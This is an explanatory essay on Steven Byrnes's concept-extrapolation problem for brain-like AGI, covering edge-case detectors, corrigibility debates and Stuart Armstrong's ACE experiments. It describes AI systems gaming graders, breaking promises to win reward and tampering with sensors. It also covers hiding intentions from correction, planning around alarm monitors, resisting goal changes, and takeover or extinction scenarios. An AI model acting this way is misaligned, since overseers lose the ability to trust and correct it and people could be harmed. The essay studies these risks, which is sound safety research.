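# Steven Byrnes on concept extrapolation: how a brain-like AGI's learned values should apply to new situations

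## The problem: a learned value meets a situation it was not learned from

Concept extrapolation is the task of extending a concept that an AI system learned in one setting to situations its learning did not cover. The term comes from the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. Steven Byrnes, another researcher in the field, considers the task one of the main obstacles to making a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe, and does not know how to overcome it. Byrnes uses "AGI" to mean AI that can do everything that people and whole societies can do with their intelligence.

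Byrnes is a physicist by training who studies the algorithms of the brain as a research fellow at the nonprofit Astera, working in Boston. His fifteen-post series, "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety", first appeared in 2022, and he announced a substantial revision in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (Byrnes, 2026). The series is about how people could safely use an AGI that learns and thinks by principles like those of the human brain. Post 14 covers concept extrapolation, and Byrnes says he holds its opinions more lightly than any others in the series. Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so the dispute rests mostly on argument and analogy, with little experimental evidence.

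### How a brain-like AGI would come to want something

Byrnes thinks the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning. This kind of algorithm learns to predict the world, uses its predictions to make plans, and adjusts what it pursues in response to a reward signal.

The AGI's predictions and concepts make up its world-model, which is very large, learned and unlabeled. A pattern of activity in it may correspond to honesty or to solar panels, but no programmer put that pattern there. The AGI thinks by combining pieces of the world-model into thoughts, many of which are plans, and Thought Assessors score each thought. A Thought Assessor is a learned function that rates a single quality, such as "this plan involves deceiving someone". It learns by comparing its output with a correct answer that arrives afterwards. On Byrnes's account, the corresponding functions in people make them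 salivate or get goosebumps just from thinking of something.

A thought's valence is the overall score that makes it attractive or unattractive. A person in debt who finds the thought of being out of debt appealing starts planning how to get there. Byrnes expects AGI motivation to work the same way, and says an AGI would "want" things in the everyday sense. What it wants traces back to its reward function, the code that supplies the signal it learns from. The human reward function makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. An AGI's source code would have a slot for the reward function, but Byrnes says nobody knows what to write there to make the AGI care whether people live or die.

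Byrnes sees two broad approaches, which he calls Social-instinct AGI and Controlled AGI. In the first, programmers give the system innate drives modelled on those behind human compassion and norm-following. In the second, they choose a motivation and build an AGI that has it. "Controlled" does not refer to guarding or confining the machine. Post 14 covers how to install a motivation under the Controlled AGI approach, and leaves aside which motivation to choose.

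### The "human flourishing" example

Suppose the programmers settle on "human flourishing" as the value to teach. Byrnes uses the phrase as a placeholder, but it has the practical advantage that people can point to examples of it on film. "I am being helpful" would be harder to teach, because the AGI would have to learn it from its own conduct, and an observer cannot easily tell sincere helpfulness from pretence.

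The AGI watches many YouTube videos. People mark, second by second, the passages that show good examples of human flourishing or in which someone says "human flourishing". A Thought Assessor learns from these marks to score thoughts for "this will lead to human flourishing". If all goes well, its score rises mainly when the AGI's own concept of human flourishing is active, and somewhat for related concepts such as happiness, love and wisdom. The programmers then stop the videos and freeze the assessor so that later experience doesn't change it. They base the reward function on that score alone and let the AGI do whatever it thinks best.

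Byrnes finds it plausible that programmers could get this far, though in the July 2024 version he was "pretty optimistic". They could fail early. For instance, the assessor might learn to respond to people saying the words "human flourishing" rather than to the concept itself, and the programmers would have to study the AGI's internal activity to rule that out. But even if the assessor learns the right concept, the central difficulty in post 14 remains.

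That concept is a fuzzy bundle of associations drawn from the world during training. The labels roughly determine the assessor's score, *f*, for the kinds of situation in the videos. The AGI then looks for the plan *p* with the highest *f*(*p*) among all the plans it can carry out. For a very powerful AGI, many of those plans lead to futures unlike anything in the videos, and no label ever tied *f* to human judgement for such futures. No future fits every association, so the highest score goes to the best partial match, which may be a strange future. A person with an equally vague idea of flourishing does less harm because they have far fewer futures to choose from.

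Byrnes (2026), in *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)*, points to an experimental analogue in image recognition. In 2015, Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka published pictures they had made by searching for images that maximise the output of a learned classifier. The pictures were bizarre, and they would have looked like static without a constraint that kept neighbouring pixels similar. They illustrate the mechanism but don't settle how an AGI would behave, because an image classifier does no planning and has no model of the world.

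Byrnes offers three guesses about where the AGI's search might end:

- The AGI takes over the world and prevents people and their society from ever changing again, because change would make the match worse.
- It wipes out actual humans in favour of an endless modified game of *The Sims*, a computer game about simulated households. Byrnes thinks the game is probably a poor match for human flourishing. It need only be a better match than anything the AGI could feasibly do with real people.
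- The world-model keeps changing as the AGI learns, while the frozen assessor goes on reading it in the old way. In time the assessor responds to something arbitrary, and the AGI kills everyone to fill the galaxy with paperclips.

He calls these random examples and attaches no probabilities to them.

### Why nobody can look up the answer

A natural remedy is to keep refining the concept as the world, and the AGI's understanding of it, change. But refinement needs some standard of correctness. For the videos, the human labels were the standard. Byrnes asks what "human flourishing" would mean in a future of brain-computer hybrid people and superintelligent evolved octopuses, and finds no obvious ground truth. More human labels wouldn't solve the problem, because the people writing them wouldn't know how to apply the concept there either.

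This differs from an ordinary error of generalisation, such as a classifier mistaking a dog for a wolf, which someone can correct by looking at the animal. An AGI might learn every fact about the octopuses, including what they will do next, and still be unable to work out from those facts whether their prosperity counts. Byrnes grants, for example, that an AGI devoted to human flourishing might stop people from becoming more than human, because "transhuman flourishing" matches the concept poorly. Some people would call that a disaster, while others would call it a fair reading of the word "human".

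### Optimising the concept anyway

In 2023 Byrnes described a way to go ahead without solving this problem, which he called a "Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like AGI". He uses "alignment" to mean that an AGI has the motivations its designers intended.

In the analogy behind the plan, someone you admire enormously tells you that the moon is wonderful. Thoughts about the moon now have high valence for you, so you gaze at it more, perhaps collect moon-themed cards, and would strongly oppose a villain who planned to blow it up. Programmers could do the same to an AGI by finding the activity in its world-model that corresponds to "human flourishing" and setting the valence of that activity very high. Byrnes does not expect the AGI to cheat by persuading itself that flourishing is already everywhere. It would judge self-deception by its present values and find it bad, just as someone who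 loves the moon would not choose to believe that it is a paper circle taped to the ceiling.

After the edit, the programmers have no control over how the AGI extends the concept. They also have to make the edit after the AGI understands human flourishing but before it is both able and willing to resist them. The AGI would also need to value useful habits and subgoals along the way, and on reflection it might come to prefer these to human flourishing itself.

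Byrnes calls this the least bad plan he knows. He is cautiously optimistic that such an AGI would not engage in mass torture, but he thinks it might wipe out humanity or bring about a very good future, and he does not know how to narrow the range. Others are more hopeful, and *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* describes the plan as one of two that are unusually specific and practical. Byrnes (2025), in *My AGI safety research*, still listed it as one of two "sketchy" ideas for a solution. In his FAQ of July 2026, he is more pessimistic about a closely related plan, writing that an effective reinforcement learner with a learned model as its reward function would, in all likelihood, end up pursuing "crazy nonsense".

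### Do chatbots already solve this?

One objection is that today's language models take vague instructions and mostly do what the person meant. *Alignment is proven tractable*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that older work on AI risk assumed nobody could convey intentions or values to a computer, and that language models have shown that assumption to be wrong. The essay calls the problem tractable but does not claim that it is solved.

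In a reply added to his series in January 2026, Byrnes writes that the coding tool Claude Code will not normally delete all the code in a file when asked to remove its memory leaks. He attributes this behavior to imitation learning and denies that it carries over to agents whose abilities come from reinforcement learning.

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) gives the reasoning. In its first phase of training, a language model learns to produce the letters that people write in each context. This turns observation directly into behaviour, so the model picks up human habits of interpretation along with the words. A brain-like AGI has no such step. If it watches someone stand in a queue and come away with ice cream, it learns that the queue leads to ice cream, but it won't want to join unless it already wanted ice cream. Similarly, it could understand perfectly what its programmers meant by "human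 flourishing" and have no desire to promote it, because that understanding is part of its world-model, while its wants come from the reward function.

One option is to use a trained model of human approval as the reward function, as companies already do when they train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Byrnes says this works for chatbots because the optimisation is gentle, with a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to the behaviour it learned by imitation. Under stronger optimisation, the chatbot exploits flaws in the approval model and may print "bean" over and over, which is harmless. A brain-like AGI would have to build all of its competence from the reward signal, so gentle optimisation would leave it helpless. Strong optimisation could make it highly capable in pursuit of the wrong thing.

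The reply implies that more reinforcement learning should weaken the good sense that language models gained from imitation, which researchers can test now. Companies increasingly use reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, which reward a program that passes its tests or an answer that matches the key. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, Byrnes (2026) guesses that even if this stage took half of all training compute, it might supply only 0.01 percent of the information a model absorbs. A commenter objected that a small amount of information can still set a model's goals and dispositions, which matter most for safety. Byrnes largely agreed, and added that if so little reinforcement learning already causes obvious trouble, that is a bad sign for heavier use.

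The best recent evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint project of OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took snapshots of OpenAI's model o3 at different points in one run of reinforcement learning, then trained two copies of each snapshot on invented documents. They taught one copy that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and taught the other the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. Of the late snapshot's two copies, the one taught that the grader rewards completion broke the promise 87 percent of the time, and the one taught that it rewards honesty did so 9 percent of the time. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

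This supports Byrnes on the direction of the effect. The late snapshot had learned what its developers wanted and sometimes acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning, but it still followed the grader. The snapshots had received no safety training, so the percentages do not describe a released product. Højmark and colleagues also found that the strength of the trend varied between tests. Their result bears on whether understanding an intention is enough to make a model follow it, but they did not test how a model extends a vague value to an unfamiliar world.

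Byrnes's later writing also makes the distinction he drew in January less sharp. *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026) traces recent incidents of aggressive cheating by language models to automatic checkers, and describes them as the behaviour of a "literal genie" that grants a wish exactly as worded. Where another language model does the grading, Byrnes expects lying and trickery instead, because a judge that reasons in ordinary language can roughly understand what an instruction means. His reply is therefore more defensible as a claim about training methods than as a claim about two separate kinds of machine.

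Byrnes's further claim, about what language models will never be able to do, has weaker support. In January 2026 he wrote only that language models were far from able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without human help. In July, in a comment under his post on imitative learning, he went further and wrote that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models cannot, "not now and not ever". He said he was not defending that opinion there and found it hard to turn into predictions. By then language models had refuted two old conjectures in mathematics, the unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture. Byrnes regards such results as small steps within ideas that people had already built, unlike the two centuries of work that produced modern number theory. That leaves only a claim about accumulating whole new bodies of knowledge,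 and he proposes no test of it. Under Byrnes's *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), a commenter cited new methods from the company Sakana for quickly updating a model from a document as evidence that this barrier is weakening too.

Byrnes writes in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that probably more than 95 percent of safety researchers expect language models to keep improving without a break in method. Even if they are right, the case of the frozen concept still matters, because Byrnes argues that language models could reach superintelligence only with far more selection for success and far less influence from human text.

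## Byrnes's three responses: refuse, ask the programmers, or want to ask

Byrnes divides concept extrapolation into two steps. The first is to notice an edge case, a situation so unlike the training examples that the AGI's concepts or preferences become ill-defined or conflict. The second is to decide what the AGI should do about it. He is cautiously optimistic about the first step. For the second, he considers three options, A to C, but doesn't think any of them is a good answer, and he lists option D as "I dunno."

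### Detecting an edge case

Byrnes has in mind a simple program that monitors the AGI's thoughts as they occur. He suggests four signs it could look for:

- **An assessor's output has a wide variance.** An assessor can produce a probability distribution instead of a single number. A wide spread means that it is unsure how to score the thought.
- **The assessors diverge in a new way.** Suppose that in training, plans that scored high for "I am being helpful" also scored high for "nobody gets hurt". A plan that scores high on one and low on the other is unfamiliar in at least that respect.
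- **The reward prediction error keeps changing sign.** This error is the gap between how well things are going and how well the AGI expected them to go. It may flip between positive and negative as the AGI attends to different aspects of one plan, much as a person feels torn.
- **The world-model settles into a state with a very low prior probability.** The AGI can make sense of the situation only by assuming something that its experience so far made extremely unlikely, which suggests confusion.

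A program can check for all four by comparing numbers inside the AGI with their usual range, without knowing what the thought is about. To understand the edge case, someone would have to work out what a pattern of activity in an unlabeled world-model represents, which Byrnes considers much harder.

The signs detect doubt, disagreement and surprise, but a learned function can also be wrong about something new with high confidence. If every assessor gives a strange plan a high score with a narrow spread, the first two signs are absent and the others may be too. The AGI's own planning makes this more likely. If an alarm lowers a plan's score, a search for high-scoring plans will favor those that don't set it off. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes argues more generally that no principled line separates a clever solution from a loophole in the specification. He also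 concedes in post 14 that he doesn't quite know how to build the detector and has no airtight argument that it would be enough.

### Option A: refuse when in doubt

Option A is conservatism. Whenever the detector fires, it forces the current thought to have negative valence, so the AGI treats the thought as a bad idea and drops it.

Caution can also come in degrees. One commenter on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, proposed that an AI should judge each outcome by a near-worst-case estimate of its value. For a plan *p*, that amounts to a score of

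μ(*p*) − *k*σ(*p*),

where μ is the AI's central estimate of the plan's value, σ is the standard deviation of that estimate, and *k* sets the degree of caution. The reason for the penalty is that the winner of a search over many plans is often a plan whose value the AI has overestimated. The more plans it compares, the larger the winner's error is likely to be, so *k* should grow with the size of the search.

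A very conservative AGI might find every plan too uncertain and do nothing. Byrnes regards this as a failure but not a dangerous one, unless the AGI is in charge during an emergency, such as a fire on an airplane. He would accept a first generation of AGIs that sometimes froze. They would be useless in a crisis that requires action within seconds, but they could still invent technology and help design safer successors.

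An AGI that always freezes is useless to its owners, so Byrnes expects them to turn the caution down until it does useful work. The setting they end up with may not be safe, and trial and error may not reveal the mistake. Today's developers train an agent, see what it does, and change something if they dislike the result. Byrnes expects this loop to fail once an AGI plans well enough to foresee the correction and hide its intentions.

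Byrnes says there are probably many ways to make a brain-like AGI more or less conservative. For instance, it could regard a bad outcome as much worse when it is at fault. People have this attitude, and someone who builds a bank-robbing robot is still to blame for the robberies. An AGI with the same attitude would presumably default to inaction when in doubt. Byrnes thinks all such adjustments involve the same trade-off between safety and usefulness.

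The programmers can also add caution through how they combine the assessors' scores. Byrnes would give the AGI several safety assessors to score whether a plan involves being helpful, avoids deceiving or manipulating anyone, leaves the AGI's own code and motivations alone, hurts nobody, is something an ethical person would plausibly do, and has a low impact by common-sense standards. Another assessor might score progress on a task, such as designing a better solar panel.

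Byrnes thinks adding these scores up is probably a bad idea, because an enormous score on one assessor could make up for a catastrophic score on another. The following table uses invented numbers for two plans. The last column caps each score's contribution at 10 points, an extreme form of diminishing returns.

| Plan | Helpful | Honest | Hurts nobody | Solar panel | Plain sum | Sum with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
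| Ordinary research | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 32 | 32 |
| Research by fraud | 8 | −40 | 8 | 100 | 76 | −14 |

The plain sum ranks the fraudulent plan higher, but the cap reverses the ranking. An acceptability threshold is even stricter. If the AGI must reject any plan that scores below zero on honesty, it must reject the fraudulent one no matter how much the solar panel improves.

Both methods rely on the honesty assessor to detect the fraud. It might miss an edge case, so an unfamiliar kind of dishonest plan could score 8. Byrnes hopes the assessor for "things an ethical person would plausibly do" would catch some of these plans, because it works more like a list of permitted actions than a list of forbidden ones. With a list of forbidden actions, an AGI blocked from one harmful plan may move to the most similar plan that nobody thought to forbid. Byrnes calls the ethical-person assessor a "feeble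 attempt" at the problem and doesn't expect it to work on its own.

### Option B: stop and ask the programmers

Byrnes would prefer an AGI that could reduce its uncertainty while staying highly cautious about whatever remained. In option B, the detector shuts the AGI down at each edge case and prints out its neural activity and the assessors' outputs. The programmers work out what the AGI was thinking about using interpretability tools, which are methods for interpreting the activity inside a learned model. They then assign the thought a valence by hand, and the AGI resumes.

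To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the detector fires 100 times in each hour the AGI spends thinking, and the team needs two hours to interpret and label each case. One hour of thinking then takes 201 hours, or more than eight days. Hiring more people helps only if they can finish each case faster, because the next case doesn't arise until the AGI resumes thinking.

The team could raise the threshold so that the detector fires only once an hour. An hour of thinking would then take three hours, but 99 thoughts that people would have examined before would go ahead unexamined. Suppose that two in every 100 of the original alarms concerned a dangerous thought. Even if the one remaining alarm always caught a dangerous thought, another would get through every hour, so 1,000 would get through over 1,000 hours of thinking. If the detector ranked thoughts no better than chance, the expected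 number would be 1,980. Most of these thoughts might never lead to action, but the team couldn't tell which ones would.

The number of alarms should fall over time because the assessors can learn from the labels. But the AGI also keeps learning, so it keeps producing new kinds of thoughts.

Byrnes calls the scheme slightly silly and uses it mainly to illustrate the idea. In the July 2024 version of post 14, he doubted it mainly because programmers probably wouldn't have interpretability tools that were reliable and detailed enough. In January 2026, he added that they would probably also lack speed and manpower, and that they would struggle to keep up with how often he expects the detector to fire. So better tools alone would no longer remove his objection.

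In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes grants that people might eventually understand any given entry in a brain-like AGI's world-model, although some might be too hard, like the thousands of hard-to-describe habits that a charismatic salesperson has picked up. But even if careful study can explain one entry, explaining millions is a different kind of task. The programmers would also have to keep pausing the AGI to re-examine it as it changed, while a less careful company let its own AGI run at full speed. He still supports interpretability as one part of a plan.

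Even a fast team could label only the cases it knew how to judge, such as fraud, and not the flourishing of superintelligent octopuses.

Byrnes also doubts that a simple algorithm can communicate the AGI's question to the programmers. When an image classifier is unsure about a picture, a program can show the picture to someone, but an AGI's thought may have no equivalent that a person could look at. People explain unfamiliar ideas by guessing what the listener already understands, choosing their words accordingly, and learning from past misunderstandings. This takes their full intelligence, so Byrnes considers letting the AGI use its own intelligence to explain what it is asking.

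### Option C: make the AGI want to ask

A person who sincerely wants to help someone will ask when unsure what that person wants, without needing a separate alarm to prompt them. In option C, the AGI has this motivation too. It could learn to spot its own edge cases better than any program its designers wrote could. It could also learn when people want it to ask and when they would rather it just continued.

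"Seek clarification in edge cases" is itself a learned concept with its own edge cases. Byrnes asks what the AGI should do if its supervisor is drunk, confused or dead, or if the AGI asks a leading question. If the AGI learned the concept from thousands of examples in which a sober person answered a neutral question, those examples may not determine whether a drunk supervisor's consent counts, or how much the AGI may steer the answer through its wording. The AGI has to extend the concept by itself, as it would have had to extend "human flourishing".

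Byrnes wanted edge-case handling to protect people if the AGI's motivations turned out wrong. Under option C, that protection is itself a motivation, so an error in the AGI's motivations can disable it. The programmers could also keep the separate detector running, but they would then face the trade-offs of options A and B again.

Installing the motivation may also be difficult, because of what Byrnes calls the first-person problem. Labeled videos can teach an AGI to recognize one person deceiving another, but he knows of no reliable way to turn that recognition into a desire not to deceive anyone itself. He would congratulate someone whose AGI disliked being deceptive, but he would want an AGI that disliked other people's deceptions shut off before it escaped control, presumably because it might act to stop them. Programmers could instead label the AGI's own actions, but this would expose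 people to those actions, and the programmers would again have trouble telling whether the AGI was sincere or pretending.

### Does a wish to help correct itself?

Option C would be much safer if an AGI that roughly wanted to help people tended to improve its own idea of helping. Researchers have argued for years about whether it would, as part of the debate over corrigibility, which here means a disposition to help people and accept their correction, including correction of the AGI's goals.

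Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, made the optimistic case in 2017. The AI he describes acts on what its overseer wants in the short term. If the overseer presses the off button, the AI switches off because the overseer prefers that. It needs only a rough model of people to predict that they want the button to work and don't want to be misled. Christiano expects these predictions to improve as the AI becomes more capable, and he thinks judging whether a plan misleads someone is easier than devising the deception.

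Such an AI also knows that its picture of the overseer's wishes is imperfect, and it tries to improve that picture because the overseer would want it to. It builds successors that share the overseer's preferences instead of its own distorted copy. Designers wouldn't have to specify human values exactly, because many imperfect starting points would lie within "a broad basin of attraction towards acceptable outcomes". Christiano compares the process to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam, because a small step to one side is harmless. He accepts that machine learning can fail in unfamiliar situations, and says that learned corrigibility doesn't adequately protect against that kind of failure.

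Byrnes objected in 2020 that the parts of the AGI that do the correcting can themselves change. He is particularly concerned about changes to its understanding of what it means for people to want something, its grasp of how people communicate, and its inclination to monitor itself. If the AGI comes to treat whatever people say under pressure as what they want, it will use that altered idea to check whether it is still serving their wishes, and it will find nothing wrong.

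He illustrates this with an AGI devoted to a supervisor, S. The AGI resolves to always help S unless S tries to hurt another person, B. With that exception, the AGI is no longer corrigible, even though the exception seems harmless because a future S who did that would be very different from the S it knows. Byrnes calls this an argument from a made-up story about a humanlike AI, and says the case for the basin seems to rest on the same kind of story.

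He also argued that an AGI can change along perhaps a million dimensions, and that corrigibility is stable only if something pulls the AGI back along each of them. Each further requirement makes stability less likely. This version of the objection is weak. Commenters pointed out that the same reasoning would imply that a risky AI won't stay risky, or that valleys are almost impossible. A single cause can produce stability in many directions at once, as erosion does in a valley.

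Byrnes replied that someone must then identify the cause. In ordinary training, a measured error corrects a model whenever its predictions worsen, but nobody has a way to measure corrigibility. One commenter suggested that the AGI's own foresight could keep its values from drifting, just as a person would refuse a pill that made them slightly more willing to murder. Byrnes answered that changes of mind, unlike the pill, don't come with a description of their effects. Someone might read about a patient in a coma, start thinking about consciousness, and end up considering murder slightly less bad. By then they wouldn't want to change back. His reply shows that wanting to avoid drift isn't enough when the AGI can't foresee what a new idea will do to it, though it doesn't show that drift is likely.

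Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AGI, is pessimistic for a different reason. As Byrnes understands the argument, a powerful AGI will have consequentialist preferences, meaning preferences about the future state of the world. An agent that cares only about reaching some future state has a reason to resist correction, because if its goal is changed, it will stop working towards the old one. On this view, corrigibility conflicts with the kind of motivation that makes an AGI powerful.

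Byrnes rejected this argument in 2021. He agrees that an AGI with no preferences about the future would get little done, but thinks an AGI could have those preferences alongside other kinds, including one for being helpful. People have such a mixture, and their societies developed language, science and a global economy. Byrnes also thinks the mixture could survive the AGI's own reflection on it. The human example shows that mixed preferences can support great abilities, but it is weaker evidence that they would keep an AGI open to correction, since people often resist attempts to change their values.

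Byrnes has become more pessimistic. In July 2024 he wrote that he was "not convinced" that a helpful AGI's preferences would correct themselves if they drifted in the sensitive areas. In January 2026 he revised this to say he didn't think they would. In both versions he described himself as uncertain but leaning pessimistic about the wider debate.

Others still disagree about whether to aim for corrigibility at all. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Max Harms argues that making corrigibility an AGI's only target is the most plausible way to build superintelligence without losing control of it. Jeremy Gillen doubts that an early attempt at this would make a superintelligence behave better.

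In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes presents the question as a dialogue between a Pessimist and an Optimist. The Pessimist says that an AGI seeking immediate approval will flatter people, and that one seeking their eventual approval will brainwash them. An AGI that prides itself on being helpful will still flatter them, because most people don't find it helpful when someone keeps disagreeing with them. The Optimist replies that a flatterer can still do useful work if people can check the results. The Pessimist dismisses the basin of attraction as "wishful thinking".

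Byrnes himself thinks that aiming for corrigibility seems "strictly worse and harder" than aiming for an AGI that seeks the truth and tells people what it finds. He is comparing the two targets for an emergency in which one group already has brain-like AGI and others are probably no more than a year or two behind. He expects his preferred target to fail as well.

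## The case that the problem can be solved: Armstrong and Wentworth

Stuart Armstrong thinks AI systems can learn concept extrapolation. He was a senior researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford before he moved to Aligned AI, a company that works on the problem. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, is hopeful because he expects an AGI to have concepts that people can understand. Byrnes names both as optimists in post 14 and hopes they are right.

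### Model splintering

Armstrong starts by observing that most human concepts refer to bundles of features that usually occur together. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer that Armstrong co-wrote, uses death as an example. A stopped heart once meant that the person would never respond again and that their brain would soon decay, so doctors could define death by the heart alone. Heart surgery then separated these features. A police AI with the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons for killing their patients. Doctors extended the concept to brain death, and they would have to extend it again if someone learned to rebuild brains.

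Armstrong calls this kind of breakdown model splintering. Value splintering is the special case in which a goal stops making sense because the concepts behind it have splintered. For instance, programmers might reward an AI for low carbon dioxide readings from a network of sensors. The readings track the gas until the AI learns to tamper with the sensors, after which it can earn the reward without serving the programmers' purpose. Concept extrapolation is the remedy for model splintering, and value extrapolation is the same remedy applied to goals.

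In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Armstrong places all cases of concept extrapolation on one continuum. It runs from a car in a new color, which is obviously still a car, to changes in the whole picture of reality, where it may be unclear what to do. Byrnes's superintelligent octopuses belong near the difficult end.

Armstrong argues that concept extrapolation is necessary for alignment and almost sufficient. He considers it necessary because nobody can write a definition of "human" or "suffering" that holds in every possible future, and a powerful optimizer tends to end up where the definition fails. He considers it almost sufficient because many other safety proposals fail in the same way. For example, one proposal penalizes an AI for gaining power, as measured by a formula. Armstrong constructed a situation in which the AI avoids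 the penalty but still gains power through a second AI that it builds. An AI that could extend the ordinary idea of power, instead of the formula, would not have this loophole.

If Armstrong is right that solving concept extrapolation is almost enough to solve alignment, then it contains most of the difficulty of alignment, and we have no reason to expect it to be easy. He says no theory shows that it can succeed or that it must fail. His optimism rests partly on history, where he sees a fairly straight line from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, although the people who wrote the phrase did not intend that result.

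### Generating the candidates, then choosing

The method has two steps. *What is Aligned AI / Stuart Armstrong working on?*, a page that explains the company's plan, lists them as keeping a set of all the extrapolations that fit the training data, and then picking a safe one. The company's first test case was the lion and husky problem. Every lion in the training pictures stands in a desert and every husky stands in snow, so the labels fit two different rules equally well:

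| Picture | Rule based on the animal | Rule based on the background |
|---|---|---|
| Lion in desert (training) | lion | lion |
| Husky in snow (training) | husky | husky |
| Lion in snow (new) | lion | husky |
| Husky in desert (new) | husky | lion |

Ordinary training produces a single classifier, often one that uses the simplest difference, such as yellow against white. Armstrong wants the system to produce both classifiers and then search unlabeled pictures for cases where they disagree. If a person labels one such picture, such as a lion in snow, that label rules out one of the classifiers.

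The unlabeled pictures also help determine which candidates are worth generating. Armstrong illustrates this with images that show one handwritten digit above another, always two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could succeed by using only the upper left curve of the top zero, or any of hundreds of other fragments. Once the system has seen many images with a zero above a one, separating the top digit from the bottom digit becomes the useful way to divide the image. By the same reasoning, a system that has never seen a lion in snow has little reason to separate the animal from its surroundings.

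Choosing the animal rule still doesn't define a lion. *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* separates definitions from distinctions. In a small world where the only dogs are small and black, "small and black" may pick them out. In a larger world, that distinction would include black rocks and exclude white poodles. The animal classifier may have learned only how lions differ from huskies, and one label on a lion in snow wouldn't determine how it classifies a camel. An AI would therefore need to repeat the two steps as its world grew.

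If nobody can supply the deciding label, the AI can pursue a cautious mixture of the candidates. Suppose it learned from videos of happy people. One candidate goal, *R*₁, is to make people happy, and the other, *R*₂, is to make videos of happy people. Armstrong suggests maximizing

*R* = log *R*₁ + log *R*₂.

Suppose, for example, that the AI has 100 units of resources and spends *x* of them on people and the rest on videos. Let *R*₁ = *x* and *R*₂ = 1,000(100 − *x*), because videos take few resources to make. The plain sum is highest at *x* = 0, when all the resources go to videos. The sum of logarithms is highest at *x* = 50, which gives many videos and many happy people. This maximum stays at *x* = 50 however few resources a video takes, because changing the factor of 1,000 only changes an added constant.

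This protects people only if the right goal is among the candidates, and only if the candidates can be satisfied together. Filan gave Armstrong an example in which they can't, where one candidate is that Filan always wants a high bank balance and the other is that he wants a low one once the Bitcoin ledger reaches a certain length. Armstrong replied that the AI should give the second candidate little weight, because nothing in people's behavior or stated wishes supports such a reversal. He also described the cautious mixture as "more a placeholder than a full method" and agreed that it doesn't really work for directly opposed values.

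His reply works for the bank balance, but some opposed readings both have evidence behind them. People already disagree about whether human flourishing would include becoming more than human. An AI could not discard either view as an arbitrary reversal, and there might be no compromise if one side wants nobody to become more than human.

Armstrong thinks that getting the right extrapolation onto the list of candidates is one of the bigger challenges, and that most of the problem is solved once it is there. He regards asking a person to choose as a stopgap for current systems. Byrnes worries more about what an AGI should do once it has found that its candidates conflict.

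### What the experiments tested

Aligned AI's published tests are small. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated an old and probably untrue story about a military tank detector that had learned to detect the weather instead. They adapted an existing image model using pictures of tanks on bright days and of empty forests on dark days. The model separated the training pictures perfectly but failed on unlabeled pictures in which brightness was a weaker clue. Their algorithm then proposed a second hypothesis and displayed the pictures on which the two hypotheses disagreed most. A person could quickly see from these that the second hypothesis was about tanks. Leask and colleagues gave no accuracy figures and no technical description of the algorithm.

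The next test used CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent starts on the left and must avoid monsters and lava to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, agents often went past it to the end of the level. This failure is called goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them for the wrong goal.

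Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to correct the failure with ACE, the company's proprietary Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. They trained a standard agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right. ACE also used rewards from such levels, then collected images from 50 levels with the coin in random places, where it received no reward. From these it produced two hypotheses, "reach the right side" and "get the coin". One version of the agent maximized the average of the two. For another version, a person looked at one picture for each hypothesis and chose the coin, after which the agent practiced on the new levels for 100,000 steps with its own estimate of the reward. Each agent then played 50,000 levels:

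| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, averaging both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

The first row matters because an agent that only runs right often hits the coin by accident. Standard training added 3.63 percentage points to that baseline, while ACE with one human choice added 16.20. Armstrong and colleagues also show a level in which the standard agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall while the ACE agent turns back for the coin.

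So the method can recover an intended goal that the training rewards left ambiguous, at least in this game. The best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. It had also practiced on levels of the new kind, and the standard agent hadn't, so some of its advantage may come from familiarity. Because ACE is proprietary, other researchers can't easily find out which part of it produced the gain.

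A simpler way to fix CoinRun is to vary the coin's position during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents coped with a coin anywhere in the level after training with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth. This works when the designers already know which two features to separate and can produce examples that separate them, which they could not do for a future that nobody has seen.

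In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) concedes that a well-trained image model could now probably solve the tank problem, and a similar one with wolves and huskies, just by having seen enough pictures. He doesn't count that as extrapolation, since the extra data makes the test cases familiar. His old tests are therefore poor evidence about what current models can do with a truly new concept.

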